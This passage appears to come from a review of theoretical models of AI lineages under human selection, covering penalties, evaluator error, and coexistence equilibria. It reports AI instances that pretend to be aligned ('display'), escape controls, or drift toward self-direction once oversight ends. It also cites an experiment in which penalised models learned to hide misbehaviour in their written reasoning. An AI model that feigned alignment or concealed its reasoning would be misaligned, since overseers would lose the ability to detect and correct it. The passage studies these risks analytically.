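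| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

A weak penalty doesn't make up for the cost of helping. A very strong one does too much damage to compliant instances that evaluators misjudge, while display instances avoid it altogether. Compliance does best only if

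*c*/(1 − 2*ε* + *cε*) < *π* < (*d* − *c*)/[*ε*(1 − *c*)]

where *d* is the cost of display or escape, whichever is cheaper. Here the penalty must be between about 12% and 56%.

Better evaluation removes the upper limit on the penalty. If evaluators are wrong only 5% of the time, any penalty above about 11% favours compliance, but if they are wrong 30% of the time, no penalty does. Penalties also fail if pretending takes less effort than helping, which seems quite possible for a capable AI. The model assumes that evaluators never catch a display instance, so its upper limit may be too strict.

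Some evidence suggests that real models respond to penalties by hiding their misbehaviour. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment that penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

To control AI, people must also remain able to work without it. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that people who keep this independence have fewer children in normal times but survive failures of AI. The rarer the failures, the less independence selection preserves among humans. Suppose independence reduces the number of children people have by 30%, AI gives up 20% by helping people, and a fully independent population could impose a penalty of 50%. If a failure occurs in one cycle out of 500 and each human generation spans 50 cycles, only about 32% independence survives. People could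 then impose a penalty of only 16%, which is less than the 20% AI gives up by helping and so too weak to make it comply.

### After the controls end

Penalties can make alignment common, but it may not last after they end, because the same kinds of help and reward as before will again determine which instances spread. If display instances had taken over while the penalties were in place, people would then discover that the AI population had been self-directed all along.

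Even genuinely aligned instances can become a minority, perhaps unnoticed at first. Suppose that 99.9% of instances are fully aligned when controls end and the rest are fully self-directed. People help both equally, shocks are rare, and the disadvantage of being aligned reduces the number of aligned instances per self-directed one by 5% each cycle. Over a human generation of 50 cycles, that ratio falls by a factor of about 13. The aligned share is 99% after one generation, 86% after two and 31% after three.

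If people keep targeting their help, the decline is slower and stops at the favoured share. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of this case, an average of at least 87% of behaviour was still aligned during the first human generation. The populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach their long-run shares, which were between 20% and 48%. Good behaviour soon after controls end is therefore weak evidence that alignment will last. Targeted help should ideally begin before controls end, while aligned instances are still common.

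These delays are based on the assumption that instances inherit fixed behaviour. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares fixed inheritance with lineages that pass on what they learn and with agents that also generate variants of themselves and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, the agents that select among their own variants adapt fastest, and those that inherit fixed behaviour adapt slowest.

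Faster adaptation helps only if the agents are improving at the right thing. In the insurance illustration, an agent that tested its variants only in normal years would score higher each time it reduced its alignment. Trying more variants would bring it to zero alignment sooner, although 71% alignment is best when shocks are included. Lo and Zhao show that real outcomes can eventually correct such an error, but this may be slow.

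### A stable equilibrium by assumption

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result from very different assumptions. The model tracks the physical security, trust and social legitimacy of every person and AI agent, and how freely each AI can develop. It combines these variables into a single score that rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI development, and falls with conflict. Every variable changes in whichever direction raises the score.

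With one variable, the equation of motion is

d*x*/d*t* = *b* − *ax* − *νx*³

Here *b* is outside support, *ν* prevents runaway growth, and *a* is the strength of restraint minus the strength of mutual reinforcement. If *a* is positive, society has exactly one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. Chakraborty proves the same for many variables if the matrix *A*, which replaces *a*, is positive definite, meaning that restraint outweighs reinforcement in every direction.

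The equation makes this result almost inevitable, because society's score can only rise and, when *a* is positive, has a single peak. Lo and Zhao's lineages share no such score, so an AI lineage can gain while humans lose.

A single stable equilibrium can also be a bad one. If *b* is 0.1 and both *a* and *ν* are 1, society settles at about 0.1, where hardly anyone benefits. Chakraborty calls any resting point of the system a "coexistence equilibrium", whether or not people do well there. Stronger governance makes his stability condition easier to meet because he adds governance to the restraint side. Conflict is on the same side, so more conflict can also make the equilibrium more secure.

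If *a* is −1 instead, society has two stable outcomes, at about 1.05 and −0.95, and its starting point determines which one it reaches. The outcome also depends on the starting point in Chakraborty's own simulations, which use a simpler system with four variables. Of the starting points he tried, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state with little benefit for anyone. Low or moderate initial AI development usually led to coexistence, while high initial development led to domination. The proof of a single equilibrium therefore can't apply to the system he simulated.

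The simulations also suggest that too much governance can undermine coexistence. A society with moderate governance reached 0.99 on an index of coexistence, compared with 0.32 for one with no governance and 0.35 for one with too much. Chakraborty presents these results as tests of a stylised model, not measurements of real societies.

### What could be measured today

Researchers could already estimate some of the quantities in Lo and Zhao's model.

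| Quantity | Possible measurement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting accuracy | Mix models with known hidden behaviour into an audit and count the errors | Real cases may be harder to spot, and people may not act on the results |
| Cost of alignment | Compare the growth of similar systems with and without a service to the public | Companies rarely run such comparisons |
| Self-restoration | Shut down agents in an isolated test network and see how many recover without help | Tests may miss what agents could do outside |
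| Chance of a shock | Count failures that affect every copy of a model | Ordinary outages aren't the lineage-wide failures in the model |
| Effect of AI on human population growth | None yet | The effects may take generations to appear |

The last two gaps are the most serious. Nobody can estimate how much alignment is worth as insurance without knowing the chance of a shock, or how much alignment people need without knowing the effect on human growth. The extinction results also assume that self-directed AI activity harms people, and that the harm grows as AI becomes more numerous. If self-directed AI did no harm, people could survive alongside it without any alignment.

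Another important assumption is that instances in a lineage choose independently, so that some can help people while others don't. If they all made the same choice in each cycle, mixing the two choices would provide no insurance. With shocks in 2% of cycles and a 10% cost, alignment would then need targeting accuracy of at least 99.4% instead of 85.5%. With perfect targeting, alignment would disappear once the AI's own restoration capacity exceeded 0.6% of the human capacity, instead of 20%. Real copies probably fall between these two cases, because they do different jobs for different users but a single developer update can change them all.

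Another assumption in the model is that the people who restore AI systems act for humanity. In practice, a failed system's owner usually decides whether to restore it. Restoration would then favor systems that are loyal to their owners, much as companies might keep only their most profitable agents, and systems that benefit people in general would have no advantage. A regulator could change this by requiring evidence of public benefit before a system restarts, but it would have to judge that benefit accurately.
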